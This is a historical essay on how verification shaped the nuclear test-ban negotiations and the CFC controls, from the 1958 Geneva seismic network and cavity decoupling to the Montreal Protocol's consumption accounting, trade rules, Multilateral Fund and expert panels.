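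The need to monitor underground tests determined the size of the network. Instruments could often detect a test, but it then had to be distinguished from an earthquake. For this, the experts relied on the first movement of the P-wave, the fastest seismic wave. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so the ground should first move down at some stations.

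The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two young American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90 per cent of events as small as one kiloton, with a clear first motion at five stations. The conference settled on a plan by William Penney, the head of the British delegation, for 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. This plan needed only a quarter of the American number because it aimed to identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more. Each post would have about 30 specialists, and the Soviet Union would have 15 to 20 posts.

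The experts expected the network to leave 20 to 100 events of at least five kilotons unidentified each year. Inspectors would have to visit the sites, look for recent tunnels and mine shafts, and perhaps drill hundreds of feet for radioactive material. The Western delegates wanted an inspection after every suspicious event. The Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member, and the conference did not resolve the disagreement.

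Scoville came away thinking that the Soviet Union did not intend to cheat. Its delegates had pressed for a system sensitive enough to detect one kiloton, which would have been odd if they had planned secret tests. The experts reported that a "workable and effective control system" was technically feasible. The next day Eisenhower proposed that negotiations begin on 31 October and offered to suspend American tests for a year from that date.

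### New data and the big hole

The experts had based their seismic estimates on a single nuclear explosion, Rainier. In October 1958 the United States set off several more underground in Nevada, in the Hardtack II series. American negotiators reported in January 1959 that the signals were weaker than the experts had assumed, so many more earthquakes would look like an explosion of a given size. They now thought the network would reach its 90 per cent standard only at about 20 kilotons rather than five.

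The Soviet Union refused for months to consider the new data, and then sent scientists to discuss it in November and December 1959. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, uses the verbatim records to show how they came to opposite conclusions from the same explosions. Each side fitted a formula for the seismic magnitude *M* of an explosion with a yield of *Y* kilotons:

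American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a one-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 3.65 by the American formula and 4.2 by the Soviet one. Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, so this difference greatly changes the number of earthquakes estimated to be larger than a one-kiloton test. The Americans estimated 25,000 a year, and the Soviets eventually estimated 3,000. The 1958 estimate had been 10,000.

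Much of the disagreement was about which readings to trust. Soviet scientists left out readings from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, where a layer deep in the earth weakens the signal. American scientists kept every reading and accused the Soviets of distorting the statistics. Barth found that every scientist sided with his own country, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a test ban was a good idea.

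The Americans also presented a theory of how to muffle an explosion. A bomb in a tight hole crushes the rock around it. In a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is low enough for the rock to spring back, and much less energy goes into seismic waves. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that this could make the signal up to 300 times smaller, so a 300-kiloton bomb might look like a one-kiloton bomb. The Soviets were outraged and asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend money on finding ways around it.

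### Project Vela

In January 1959 the American government asked a panel under Lloyd Berkner the narrower question of how to improve the Geneva system "without increasing the number of manned control posts", according to the US State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*. The panel suggested 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten, along with unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake zones. It thought that setting off an explosion in a cavity would probably reduce its apparent size about tenfold.

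Berkner's panel also recommended spending about $18 million a year on seismology, which had been getting about $0.7 million a year in the United States. The Defense Department provided the money through Project Vela, which paid for about 125 standard seismic stations around the world. Data from these stations also provided important evidence for plate tectonics.

By 1962 the results were mostly encouraging. Seismometers in deep boreholes picked up signals five to ten times more clearly against the background noise. Better records cut the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. But when the United States exploded a three-kiloton bomb 350 metres down in a New Mexico salt formation, seismologists calculated a depth of about 130 kilometres, which would indicate an earthquake.

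### Three inspections or seven

Better instruments reduced the number of doubtful events, and the American government came to want fewer inspections on Soviet territory. The table follows Richards and Zavales except for the last row.

| Date | American demand, per year | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | About 20 | No number |
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| August 1962 | Fewer than 12 to 20 | None |
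| After the Cuban missile crisis | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 3 |

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach those who want to verify limits on AI, notes that neither of the final numbers came from a seismologist. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. In 1962 American officials expected 10 to 15 unidentified Soviet seismic events a year above magnitude 4.75. Suppose there are 12, all of them earthquakes, and a government hides three tests among them. If inspectors choose sites at random and never miss a test at a site they visit, three inspections have a 52 per cent chance of catching at least one test and seven have an 88 per cent chance. The difference is substantial, but each government still had to decide what chance was good enough.

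The Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy. Kennedy also had to get any treaty through the Senate, and by the spring of 1963 it appeared that a full ban would fail there even if the two governments agreed on how many inspections to allow. On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, without a pause in underground tests. Negotiators in Moscow tried briefly for a full ban and then finished the smaller treaty in ten days. The Partial Test Ban Treaty contained no verification provisions, because each side could watch for the tests it banned with its own instruments.

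The treaty therefore dealt with the fallout that the public had feared since Bravo, and fallout dropped sharply. It did so without the monitoring system that governments had commissioned in 1958. That system had been expensive and contentious mainly because it had to detect underground tests, which frightened people much less. The nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

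### Honest doubt and useful doubt

Opponents of a full ban used the technical doubts. Teller had suggested the research on cavities, and Latter opposed a test ban. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records someone saying that a breakdown over controls would look much better to the public than one over the link with wider disarmament. Later in the same meeting, officials heard about the Hardtack II data. In 1959 Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s the accepted figure was about zero.

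Still, the doubts were genuine. Hans Bethe, a physicist who strongly supported a test ban, defended the cavity theory in Geneva alongside Latter. Barth found no instruction to the American scientists to emphasise disagreement. First motion also proved an unreliable test, because background noise often hides whether the ground first moved up or down.

A working method for telling explosions from earthquakes came too late for the negotiations. It relied on surface waves, which spread along the ground and are, on average, about six times smaller for an explosion than for an earthquake with equally strong P-waves. Seismologists began publishing this finding in 1963, and the stations that Vela had funded allowed them to use it worldwide. Muffling explosions also proved much harder than Latter's theory implied. By 1965 an American project had spent more than $3.2 million preparing to build a cavity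 for an explosion of just 100 tons, and construction had not begun.

Doubts about monitoring were only one obstacle to a full test ban. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists had the monitoring capability the United States had wanted in 1963, yet both superpowers kept testing. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had supported the partial treaty on condition that an extensive underground testing programme continue, because they wanted to develop weapons. Technical doubts probably made a full ban harder to reach in 1963, but they also gave people with other reasons for testing a respectable argument against it.

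### The Group of Scientific Experts

In 1976 governments commissioned design work again, although no treaty was close. Console's *The GSE Story* traces the decision to two papers that Sweden submitted that March to the disarmament conference in Geneva. On 22 July the conference set up a Group of Scientific Experts to consider how countries could cooperate in detecting and identifying seismic events.

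The group met once or twice a year for two decades, and more than 50 countries took part. Each report and procedure required consensus. The group started by reviewing research, then specified how stations should record and exchange data and what international data centres should do with it. Members tested parts of this system together in 1984 and ran a larger test in the early 1990s.

The scientists of 1959 argued over instruments and formulas while a treaty depended on the answers. The Group of Scientific Experts could settle such questions years before diplomats needed the results. It also had far more data, because the nuclear powers were setting off about one underground explosion a week.

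### A design that no government ordered

In the early 1980s the public became alarmed again, this time about nuclear war itself. About a million people gathered in New York in June 1982 as part of a campaign to freeze the arms race. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests and invited the United States to do the same, but President Reagan declined.

Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international organisation of legislators, then commissioned the American seismologist Charles Archambeau to design a way to verify a joint halt to testing. He proposed clusters of stations around the test sites. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) gives a first-hand account of what followed. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, suggested a private laboratory to detect explosions and said, "We do not need anyone's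 permission to make it." In May 1986 he signed an agreement with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and in July American seismologists began installing equipment about 200 kilometres from the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

They used seismometers that recorded higher frequencies than usual, because small explosions are easier to tell apart from earthquakes at those frequencies. They put the permanent seismometers in boreholes 100 metres deep and set off chemical explosions nearby to measure how well the rock carried seismic waves. Soviet seismologists visited Nevada in return two years later.

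Velikhov was exaggerating about permission, since he had to get his government's approval before he signed and the Americans needed permits to export the equipment. But no government had asked for the design. The stations also showed that the Soviet Union would now allow foreign instruments near its most secret sites. Its refusal to do so had been a large part of the problem in 1963. Von Hippel and colleagues, describing their own achievement, say this had a dramatic effect in the House of Representatives, which voted in August 1986 for a conditional halt to tests above one kiloton. The Senate took another six years to agree to a halt, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. A law of October 1992 stopped American tests and required the government to start negotiating a full ban.

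### The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty

Negotiations opened in Geneva in January 1994. The negotiators' mandate, published by the Acronym Institute, required them to take account of the work of the Group of Scientific Experts. The group began a full-scale trial of its system in January 1995, during the talks, and the treaty's seismic network came largely from its design. The UN adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. Daley cites the group as evidence that shared technical testing can come before political agreement, though he adds that its work took two decades and had the support of an established diplomatic framework. The group's work made the treaty quicker to write once governments wanted one, which they didn't for most of those twenty years.

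The International Monitoring System has 170 seismic stations, about as many as in the Geneva plan of 1958. Fifty send data continuously to a centre in Vienna, and the other 120 send it on request. Other stations detect sound in the oceans or very low-pitched sound in the air, or sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases. Richards and Zavales put the detection limit in Eurasia and North America at about magnitude 3.25, well below any limit the negotiators of 1963 had asked for.

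The treaty also settles the old argument about who orders an inspection. Any party may request one, and it goes ahead if at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members approve. No country has a veto, and there is no annual quota on inspections.

But no one can request an inspection yet, because the treaty enters into force only 180 days after all 44 listed countries have ratified it. In July 2026, 188 countries had signed and 179 had ratified, according to the CTBTO (2026), the body preparing for the treaty to take effect. Nine of the 44 required ratifications were still missing: those of China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia had ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. More than 90 per cent of the 337 planned monitoring facilities are already running, at a cost of about $130 million a year, and they detected every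 test that North Korea has announced.

Governments have thus built and paid for a verification system for a treaty that does not yet bind them. Since 1998, only North Korea is known to have tested nuclear weapons. Both Trump administrations have accused Russia and China of small secret tests. Von Hippel and colleagues say the United States has offered no evidence against Russia and only ambiguous seismic evidence against China. On-site inspections might settle the question, but inspectors have no right to conduct them until the treaty is in force.

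## How did alarm about CFCs become a treaty?

The test-ban treaty has a working monitoring system but is not in force. With CFCs, governments committed first and left much of the engineering for later. When they agreed in September 1987 to halve their use of CFCs, scientists had not yet shown that the chemicals caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and for many uses nobody could buy a substitute. Public alarm about CFCs predated the ozone hole and grew out of an argument about aircraft.

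### Supersonic airliners

Around 1970 several governments were funding supersonic airliners that would fly in the stratosphere. In 1971 the American chemist Harold Johnston warned that nitrogen oxides in their exhaust could destroy ozone through a catalytic cycle like chlorine's.

The American government commissioned a large study, the Climatic Impact Assessment Program, which reported in 1975. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) says the study found that exhaust from supersonic aircraft threatened the ozone layer, and that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone six times more efficiently. Andersen and colleagues, who themselves worked on the CFC phase-out, say the study also helped to end American plans for a supersonic fleet. That is doubtful, because Congress had cut off funding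 for the aircraft in March 1971, before Johnston published his warning. The study mattered more because it gave chemists measurements and methods they could apply to other pollutants.

### What Molina and Rowland predicted

Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, used that research in a June 1974 paper in *Nature* on what eventually happens to CFCs. The amount in the lower atmosphere roughly matched everything industry had ever made, so nothing seemed to be removing them. They found no important role for rain, the oceans or sunlight near the ground. The remaining possibility was ultraviolet light in the stratosphere, and they calculated that an average molecule would last between 40 and 150 years before that light destroyed it.

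Long lifetimes meant that the chemicals would build up. If industry released the same amount every year, the quantity in the air would keep growing until as much broke down each year as industry added:

final quantity = yearly release × average lifetime

In 1974 the air held about five years' worth of CFC production. If production stayed steady and CFCs lasted 50 years, the air would eventually hold 50 years' worth, or ten times as much. If they lasted 150 years, it would hold thirty times as much. Molina and Rowland gave this range of ten to thirty times, but American production had been growing by 8.7 per cent a year, which doubles output in a little over eight years.

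Molina and Rowland used the aircraft research to judge how serious this was. At 1972 production rates, CFCs would eventually release about 50 million chlorine atoms a second above each square centimetre of the earth. Other scientists had estimated that nitric oxide from aircraft, released at the same rate, would reduce total ozone by 6 per cent. Molina and Rowland did not estimate the percentage loss from CFCs, but they concluded that the atmosphere probably could not absorb even current releases without important consequences.

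All this was based on calculation, and nobody had yet measured chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere or detected any loss of ozone. Molina and Rowland considered only reactions between gases, and admitted that scientists knew essentially nothing about how chlorine reacts with solid particles at that height, the process behind the ozone hole. They also pointed out that CFCs take years to drift upwards, so any damage would keep getting worse for some time after emissions fell. Waiting to detect damage before cutting emissions would therefore lead to more of it.

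### Spray cans

Molina and Rowland took their findings to the press with help from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. They warned that losing 10 per cent of the ozone layer could cause 80,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. They asked people to stop buying spray cans that used CFCs and asked governments to ban them.

Spray cans were an easy target because people could do without them far more easily than they could do without refrigerators. Visionlearning's *Scientific Research* puts annual sales of cans using CFCs at 2.3 billion by 1968. Oregon and the cities of Berkeley and Ann Arbor banned them. SC Johnson then broke with the rest of the industry and advertised products without CFCs, and other companies followed. The new propellants turned out to be much cheaper.

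The rest of the aerosol industry fought back. CFC manufacturers bought full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and a trade magazine suggested that Molina and Rowland were Soviet agents. But companies also paid for serious research. In 1972, two years before the paper, DuPont had invited other producers to study what happened to their chemicals in the environment. Nineteen companies joined the programme, which spent at least $20 million on studies at universities and government laboratories.

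A task force of US federal agencies decided in 1975 that CFCs were a legitimate cause for concern, and that the government should restrict them unless a study by the National Academy of Sciences removed that concern. The Academy's two reports, published in September 1976, supported the theory that CFCs destroy ozone. They estimated that continued releases would eventually destroy about 7 per cent of the ozone layer, with a possible range of 2 to 20 per cent. The Academy advised the government to wait up to two years for better measurements before regulating. Officials began preparing rules anyway, and in 1978 three agencies banned CFCs from all but essential sprays.

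Public alarm clearly helped produce this ban, and the government asked scientists for advice before imposing it. But there was little left to design, because nearly every American company had already switched by 1978, according to Andersen and colleagues. IISD lists the ban among the responses to the ozone hole, but the ban came seven years before anyone reported the hole.

### Why action stalled

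Canada and Sweden also banned most CFC sprays, while most of Europe went on using them. The American ban applied only to sprays. In October 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that CFC emissions were a significant and growing threat and that only substantial cuts would be enough, but it then proposed no rules for years. According to *Evaluation of Litigation Risks in Relation to Government Decisions* (Colson, 1987), a State Department legal memorandum, the agency explained that newer research had superseded the science behind the announcement and left too much uncertain.

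There was some truth in this. As chemists measured reaction rates more accurately, the forecasts changed a great deal. In 1979 the Academy expected an eventual ozone loss of about 16 per cent. A chronology from the New Jersey Institute of Technology gives the Academy's 1982 estimate as 5 to 9 per cent, and by 1984 the figure was only 2 to 4 per cent. After such a large drop in five years, a politician could reasonably wonder whether the estimate would soon reach zero.

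Industry exploited the doubt. Makers of refrigerators and air conditioners denied the science, said that substitutes were unsafe or unavailable, and predicted economic ruin. Andersen and colleagues think that paid sceptics did little to slow the phase-out, because respected scientists took care to explain their findings to officials. That may be true of the years after 1985, but it is harder to believe of the early 1980s, when the American government imposed no new controls. Even without a campaign, though, falling estimates of ozone loss and President Reagan's dislike of regulation would probably have caused delay.

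### The lawsuit and the Vienna Convention

In November 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council sued the EPA. The Clean Air Act required the agency to regulate any substance that it could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer and so endanger the public. The group argued that the agency had reached that conclusion about CFCs in 1980 and therefore had to regulate them. The two sides settled, and in May 1986 a judge ordered the EPA to propose rules within a year, or explain why it would not, and to make a final decision by November 1987. He later extended these deadlines to December 1987 and August 1988.

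The order left the agency free to decide against new rules. But in June 1987 Colson relayed a colleague's view that a court would overturn such a decision because the government had already said so much about the danger. American companies might therefore face strict rules at home that did not apply to their foreign competitors.

Diplomats had meanwhile spent three years drafting an international agreement under the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). The United States wanted a worldwide ban on CFC spray cans, which would have cost American companies little because they had already given up the cans. *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), an essay from Central College in Iowa, recounts that the European Community offered a cut of 30 per cent. The two sides could not agree, so the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which governments adopted in March 1985, contained no limits on CFCs.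 It committed members to research, monitoring and exchanging information, and mentioned CFCs only in an annex.

A resolution adopted at the same conference turned out to matter more. According to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*, it gave UNEP the power to start talks on a protocol to control the chemicals. Governments therefore had a mandate to negotiate two months before the world heard of the ozone hole. Some were in no hurry to use it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1985)644* (1985) put off a full review of European policy until a new international scientific assessment was ready.

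### The ozone hole

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had been falling sharply every spring. In 1981 instruments at several Antarctic stations had already recorded a drop of about 20 per cent, but none of the scientists published the readings or compared them with those from other stations. A Japanese team described the loss in 1984 without realising its importance. An American satellite had also been recording low values, and in August 1985 NASA used its data to show the hole in pictures that soon became famous.

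Farman confidently blamed CFCs. Andersen and colleagues, who admire the discovery, say he went beyond his evidence. The models of the time had not predicted a loss anywhere near that large, and changes in air movement over the pole might also have explained it. In June 1986 two groups of scientists proposed that chlorine reacting on the surfaces of polar clouds was responsible. They were right, but nobody had yet taken the measurements in the Antarctic stratosphere that could confirm it.

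### DuPont changes its position

In 1986, before the negotiations resumed, officials, scientists and company representatives discussed the problem at a series of workshops. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) says that Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, used one of them, at Leesburg, Virginia, to persuade sceptical companies that the threat was real and that they should accept an international agreement.

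In September 1986 the American industry's main lobbying group said it would support limits on the growth of CFCs, and DuPont announced that it would call for limits on world production. GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, an article from a Geneva foundation for science diplomacy, says that DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, so its change of position mattered. But DuPont did not endorse a phase-out until 1988, after the treaty was signed.

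DuPont had commercial reasons to change its mind. Adil Najam, a scholar of environmental diplomacy interviewed by GESDA, argues that the big Western producers were losing ground to new competitors in countries such as Mexico and India, and expected to do better in a market for substitutes that only they knew how to make. The lawsuit gave DuPont another reason. Environmental History's *This Day in History* quotes a company spokesman saying in 1986 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". DuPont could say this and still want a treaty, because a treaty would also bind its foreign competitors.

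Manufacturers had also admitted in June 1986 that they could probably make safe substitutes if customers would pay enough. The following year, experts brought together by the EPA estimated that the substitutes would cost three to five times as much as CFCs, which sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. The experts thought that containing and recycling CFCs would be cheaper and quicker.

### The bargaining

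Talks on the protocol began in Geneva in December 1986, where the United States proposed a worldwide cut of 95 per cent. The US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in France to Multiple Recipients* (1986) reported that only 25 governments came, fewer than half the number UNEP had expected, and that China and India stayed away. The European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union seemed willing to change their positions, but nobody knew by how much.

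At the next round, in Vienna in February, European and American delegates disagreed about how quickly ozone would disappear. Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who ran UNEP, feared that some governments would use the dispute as an excuse to do nothing. In April he brought the leading modellers together at Würzburg in West Germany and had them apply their different models to the same nine sets of controls. The results were close. The modellers agreed that a complete worldwide freeze on emissions would keep the loss of ozone below 2 per cent until 2050, and that controlling only the two most common CFCs would not be enough. Tolba told the negotiators later that month that they could no longer cite scientific disagreement as a reason to oppose controls. (All the models left out the process that was producing the ozone hole, so their agreement was not proof that they were right.)

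The UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) records what the main participants wanted at that April meeting in Geneva.

| | Cuts | Other demands |
|---|---|---|
| Tolba | Freeze in 1990, then 20 per cent every two years, reaching zero in 2000 | Scientific reviews every four years |
| United States | Freeze, then steps towards ending all but a few uses | Include halons; make it unprofitable to stay out |
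| European Community | Freeze, then 20 per cent; more only after a review | Limit production; treat the Community as one unit |
| Japan | A "realistic" limit that many countries could accept | Shared access to substitute technology |
| Soviet Union | A modest start | A list of chemicals with a scientific basis |
| Switzerland | 50 per cent within five years | Name further chemicals for later control |
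| Argentina | Lighter limits for developing countries | Help with research and substitutes |

The Community was less united than the table suggests. West Germany's delegate wanted severe restrictions at once. He said it would probably be too late to prevent harm to human health by the time anyone could prove it. Belgium and Denmark later supported the American position in private.

By the end of the meeting, governments had accepted a freeze on the main CFCs and a cut of 20 per cent. They were still arguing over whether to cut another 30 per cent, and over what to limit. The Community wanted to limit production, because there were only a few factories to watch. The United States wanted to limit consumption, meaning production plus imports minus exports. Robert Reinstein, a trade official who negotiated this part of the treaty, explains the American objection in an oral history published by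 ADST, which records diplomats' recollections. European companies exported about 40 per cent of what they made. If the treaty limited only production, they could supply Europe by exporting less, and countries that relied on imports would bear the shortage.

Reinstein says that he and a friend from the European Commission agreed over dinner and a good deal of beer to limit both production and consumption, with some room for companies to close one plant and increase production at another. Neither man had permission to suggest this, so they asked a Swedish delegate to propose it and pretended it was new to them. The Europeans accepted it fairly easily, but Reinstein had to overcome the EPA's objections during the final conference.

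Argentina argued that rich countries caused more than 80 per cent of the pollution and could not expect poor ones to make the same cuts. Delegates largely accepted this but disagreed about the form of the exemption. Reinstein remembers the developing countries as absent from the talks. Few attended, and Ghana complained about that, but Egypt's delegate chaired two of the working groups in April and Argentina took an active part from the first round. The State Department's list of countries at Montreal includes South Korea, which Reinstein says did not come.

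### Reagan's decision

The American delegation nearly lost the support of its own government. Officials at several departments were arguing for Europe's proposed 20 per cent cut before the April round, according to Negroponte in *Negotiations to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), a collection of declassified documents, shows how the dispute reached the president. Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, led a group that questioned the science and opposed the second cut. The State Department and the EPA thought a treaty with only a 20 per cent cut might be worse than none, because people would believe the problem was solved.

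In May 1987 the president's economic advisers, who had been sceptical about regulation, estimated that a freeze and a 20 per cent cut would eventually prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, with benefits roughly 100 times the costs. Cutting another 30 per cent would prevent 78,700 more. Europe had already accepted the freeze and the first cut, which accounted for more than nine-tenths of the estimated lives saved, but the advisers concluded that the second cut was worth its cost too.

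George Shultz, the secretary of state, also warned that a retreat would embarrass the United States abroad and might leave it with controls that applied only to American companies. On 18 June Reagan heard both sides and wrote in his diary that he did not have the answers. Within a week he had approved every option the State Department supported. Nobody knows exactly why, but the archive credits Shultz and the economists, and notes that some scholars point to the skin cancers that doctors had removed from Reagan. The White House did not announce the decision.

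Reagan's instructions called for a freeze at 1986 levels, followed by a 20 per cent cut and then a further 30 per cent. This was a little over half of what American negotiators had asked for in December, but far more than the European Community, Japan or the Soviet Union had wanted.

### Montreal

When the final conference opened in September, the United States demanded a stricter condition for the treaty to take effect. The existing draft required ratification by the United States and any one other large producer. The Americans now wanted nearly all the large producers to ratify first, so that foreign companies could not gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Move May Stall Ozone-Layer Treaty*. Delegates agreed that the treaty would take effect once eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

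The other terms were close to Reagan's instructions. The US State Department's *Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), a cable sent to every American embassy that October, describes a freeze on five CFCs from July 1989, then a cut of 20 per cent by 1994, rising to 50 per cent by 1999. Halons would face only a freeze. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals could delay compliance by ten years, and members would restrict trade with countries that stayed out. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed on 16 September. The Soviet Union and China attended but did not sign that day, and India sent only an observer.

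The 50 per cent cut was a political compromise between the American and European positions. No scientist had calculated that it would be enough to protect the ozone layer, and the models delegates relied on could not explain the ozone loss over Antarctica. *Global environmental politics*, an MIT article written several years later, says that many people saw the treaty as a triumph of foresight, while others thought that commercial interests and national politics had delayed it until serious damage was under way. Both views are fair, because governments acted before they had proof, but thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's warning.

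They had also acted before industry was ready. In a list of controlled chemicals and possible replacements in UNEP's April report, scientists put the world's commercial production of each of three promising substitutes in 1985 at zero. That year factories made about 940 million kilograms of the three main CFCs. The State Department told its embassies that the treaty would give companies a strong incentive to develop alternatives, which was reasonable to hope for but not certain.

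An expedition was studying the ozone hole while the delegates met. Its scientists released their first findings on 30 September, two weeks after the signing. In mid-September, ozone over Antarctica had been about 15 per cent lower than in the worst previous year. The evidence suggested that both chemistry and weather were involved, and the scientists expected to need another six months to work out how.

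## How does the Montreal Protocol work, and why did it grow stricter?

In 1987 an expedition flew a research aircraft into the cold air circling Antarctica and recorded a steep rise in chlorine monoxide and a steep fall in ozone in the same places. By the spring of 1988 this evidence had left few specialists in doubt that CFCs caused the ozone hole. When the Montreal Protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, many governments already considered its 50 per cent cut too small, and within four years they had replaced it with a ban.

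The 1987 treaty set the accounting rules and the first cuts. It left members to convene expert panels later, approve technologies for destroying the chemicals, list products for trade restrictions and decide how to treat a country that broke the rules. In each of these cases, the mandate came before the design, as the three-stage claim predicts. The accounting rules were an exception, because negotiators worked them out while still arguing about the size of the cuts.

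### Counting the chemicals

A kilogram of one controlled chemical can do far more damage than a kilogram of another. The treaty therefore gives each an ozone-depleting potential, which is the ozone loss it causes relative to the same weight of CFC-11. CFC-12 has a potential of 1, like CFC-11 itself. CFC-113 has 0.8, and halon 1301 has 10. Governments multiply the tonnage of each chemical by its potential, add up the results and work out the country's consumption:

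consumption = production + imports − exports

Suppose that in 1986, the baseline year, a country produced 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and 500 tonnes of CFC-113, imported 200 tonnes of CFC-12 and exported 300 tonnes of CFC-11. Its consumption was

(1,000 × 1) + (500 × 0.8) + (200 × 1) − (300 × 1) = 1,300 weighted tonnes

A 50 per cent cut leaves the country 650 weighted tonnes. The government can make the cuts in whichever industry can give up CFCs most cheaply. For example, if it stopped making CFC-113, it would cut 400 weighted tonnes and need to cut only 250 more from other CFCs. It could not cut halons instead, because the treaty puts them in a separate group with its own limit.

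The gas in a refrigerator counts as consumption when a factory makes it or a ship brings it in, not when it leaks out, which may be decades later. Counting is therefore limited to a small number of chemical plants and ports, but it leaves out the CFCs already sealed inside old equipment and foam. Finished products don't count as imports either.

The potentials are scientific estimates, and members can revise them. University of Oregon's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records that in 1995 members lowered the figure for methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6, so 1,000 tonnes of the pesticide counted as 600 weighted tonnes instead of 700.

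A separate limit on production used the same weights. Producers could exceed it by 10 per cent, later 15, mainly to supply developing countries. The treaty also let a country add to its 1986 baseline the output of any plant already under construction and part of a national plan, which suited the Soviet Union.

### Trade with countries that stayed out

A company facing a ban at home might have moved its factory to a country outside the treaty and shipped CFCs back. To prevent this, members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Later they were to stop importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. They also had to discourage exports of the technology for making CFCs and could not give new subsidies or loans for such exports.

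Exports were harder to deal with because a rich country could lower its consumption figure by selling to non-members. From January 1993, those sales no longer counted as a deduction. If the 300 tonnes in the example had gone to a non-member, the country's consumption would have been 1,600 weighted tonnes instead of 1,300. Developing member countries could not export to non-members at all. A non-member could ask for an exemption from the import bans if it could show that it kept to the same limits.

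By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. The trade limits probably contributed, since a country without its own CFC factory risked losing its supply if it stayed out, but by then developing countries could also gain money by joining.

Smuggling became a problem in the 1990s, when rich countries had banned CFCs but factories elsewhere were still making them cheaply. In 1997 the parties required each government to license imports and exports, which lets officials compare the exports one country reports with the imports another reports. All members now have licensing systems, according to *Montreal Protocol at 30* (2018) by Birmpili, who then headed the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty.

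### Developing countries and the Multilateral Fund

The 1987 text let a developing country delay each cut by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year. In the meantime, its consumption could rise to that level. China and India together had about 1.9 billion people, so they could have used 570,000 weighted tonnes a year. That is more than half of the world's 1985 production of the main CFCs.

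China and India did not join at first. They did not see why they should give up a cheap technology and then buy expensive substitutes from the companies that had caused the problem. The 1987 text offered them little more than a promise to "facilitate" aid and access to alternatives. Developing countries asked for a dedicated fund, but the American government initially refused, partly because it feared setting a precedent for climate change. It dropped its opposition shortly before the parties met in London in June 1990. There the parties created the Multilateral Fund and promised it $160 million for its first three years, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

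The Fund pays incremental costs, meaning the extra cost of doing without a controlled chemical. If a refrigerator maker has to replace its filling equipment, the Fund can pay for that but not for a larger factory. The Executive Committee has seven developing and seven developed countries as members, and its decisions need a majority in each group. It meets twice a year to approve projects. Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects* reports that a recent meeting approved $14 million for UNIDO, one of the agencies that carry out the projects, to run 43 of them in 22 countries, including ammonia freezing for Morocco's fishing industry. By 2018 the Fund had contributed more than $3.8 billion, according to Birmpili. That is a small sum for changing how factories across the developing world made refrigerators, foam and electronics.

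### The expert panels

The treaty required governments to convene expert panels at least a year before each review of the controls, with the first review due in 1990. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, set up four panels before governments had convened any. He did so in October 1988, at a conference in The Hague, and asked governments to endorse the panels the following May. They covered science, environmental effects, technology and economics. Tolba wanted to give delegates "something for them to chew on when they met", he recalls in TEAP (2007), the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's history of itself. The technology and economics panels merged in 1990 to form TEAP.

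Tolba also let the technology panel recruit engineers from industry, because they knew about new methods long before scientific journals described them. The panel set up a committee for each group of uses, such as refrigeration, foams and solvents. It sent its reports to governments without political review.

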